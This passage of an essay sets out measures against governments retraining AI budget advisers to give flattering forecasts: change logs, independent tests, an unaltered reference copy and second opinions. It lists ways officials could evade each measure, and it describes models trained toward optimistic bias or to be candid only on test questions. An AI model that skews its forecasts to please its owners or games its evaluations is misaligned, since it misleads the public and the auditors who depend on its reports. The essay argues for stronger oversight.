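| Ban on training for approval | A reason for subordinates to refuse | Ignore it |
| Logged changes | A record of when the model changed and who agreed | Leave out the entry, or use a second, unlogged model |
| Published test results | Evidence for lenders and foreign observers | Train the model for the test, or invent the scores |
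| Unaltered reference copy | A direct comparison with the retrained model | Destroy it, unless there are copies abroad |
| Mandatory second opinion | A forecast the leader didn't shape | Stop reading it, or retrain that adviser too |

A log is more useful if nobody can secretly rewrite it. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so deleting an old entry breaks every later link. If the government also sends the latest hash abroad each week, foreigners can detect a later alteration without seeing the confidential contents. They still couldn't tell whether the government had left something out from the start. The log should cover instructions as well as weights because, as Lawfare points out, an owner can change a system prompt quickly. Anthropic already publishes the prompts it writes for Claude.

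OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec are a precedent for published tests (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). For a government adviser, an outside body would have to write new questions each time and run the tests itself. Otherwise the engineers could train the model to be candid only on the test questions.

The reference copy is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it makes a bias visible long before the results come in. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest yearly forecasts of tax receipts typically miss by 2 percentage points in either direction, and that retraining adds 1 point of optimism. Without the copy, an auditor who averages the errors over n years would have an uncertainty of about 2/√n points. After 16 years, this falls to half a point, just small enough for a 1-point bias to stand out.

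If the auditor had both versions of the model, they could give each the same 100 sets of tax figures in an afternoon. If the difference between two honest versions also varied by about 2 points from one set to the next, the uncertainty in the average would be 2/√100, or 0.2 points. The bias would be five times as large. The auditor would still need to find out whether the new version was too optimistic or the old one too pessimistic. Figures from recent months would help if neither version had been trained on the results.

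A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the ministry started from an open-weight model, copies already exist in other countries. But to compare that model with the retrained one, foreigners would also need the retrained model's answers and the tax data behind them. A government can prevent the comparison by publishing neither. If it publishes false data, even a candid model can give the wrong forecast.

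Foreign lenders can impose a penalty that domestic courts can't. Suppose a government owes 100 billion and replaces a fifth of that debt each year. Lenders charge an extra quarter of a percentage point on new debt unless the government logs changes to its budget adviser and leaves a reference copy with an agreed institution abroad. Refusing would cost 50 million in the first year, and 250 million a year once the government had replaced all the debt. That might persuade a leader who cared about the money, but a ruler with large oil revenues and no debt would lose nothing by refusing.

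A second opinion may be the only remaining option for such a ruler. It works without an enforcer if the ruler privately wants the truth. An unaltered copy of the old adviser can provide it without the risks a human critic would run, but a ruler who doesn't want the truth can leave that copy switched off.

A ban could accomplish much more where courts are independent, but a judge would still need proof that the ministry had broken it. The judge could see from the log what the engineers had rewarded, and from the reference copy how far the forecasts had moved, and could then have that copy restored. A parliament that wanted a ban should therefore set up the log and the reference copy first. Both would be worth having even if the ban never passed, because the ministry could still repair its model, but it would be much harder to spoil the model unnoticed.
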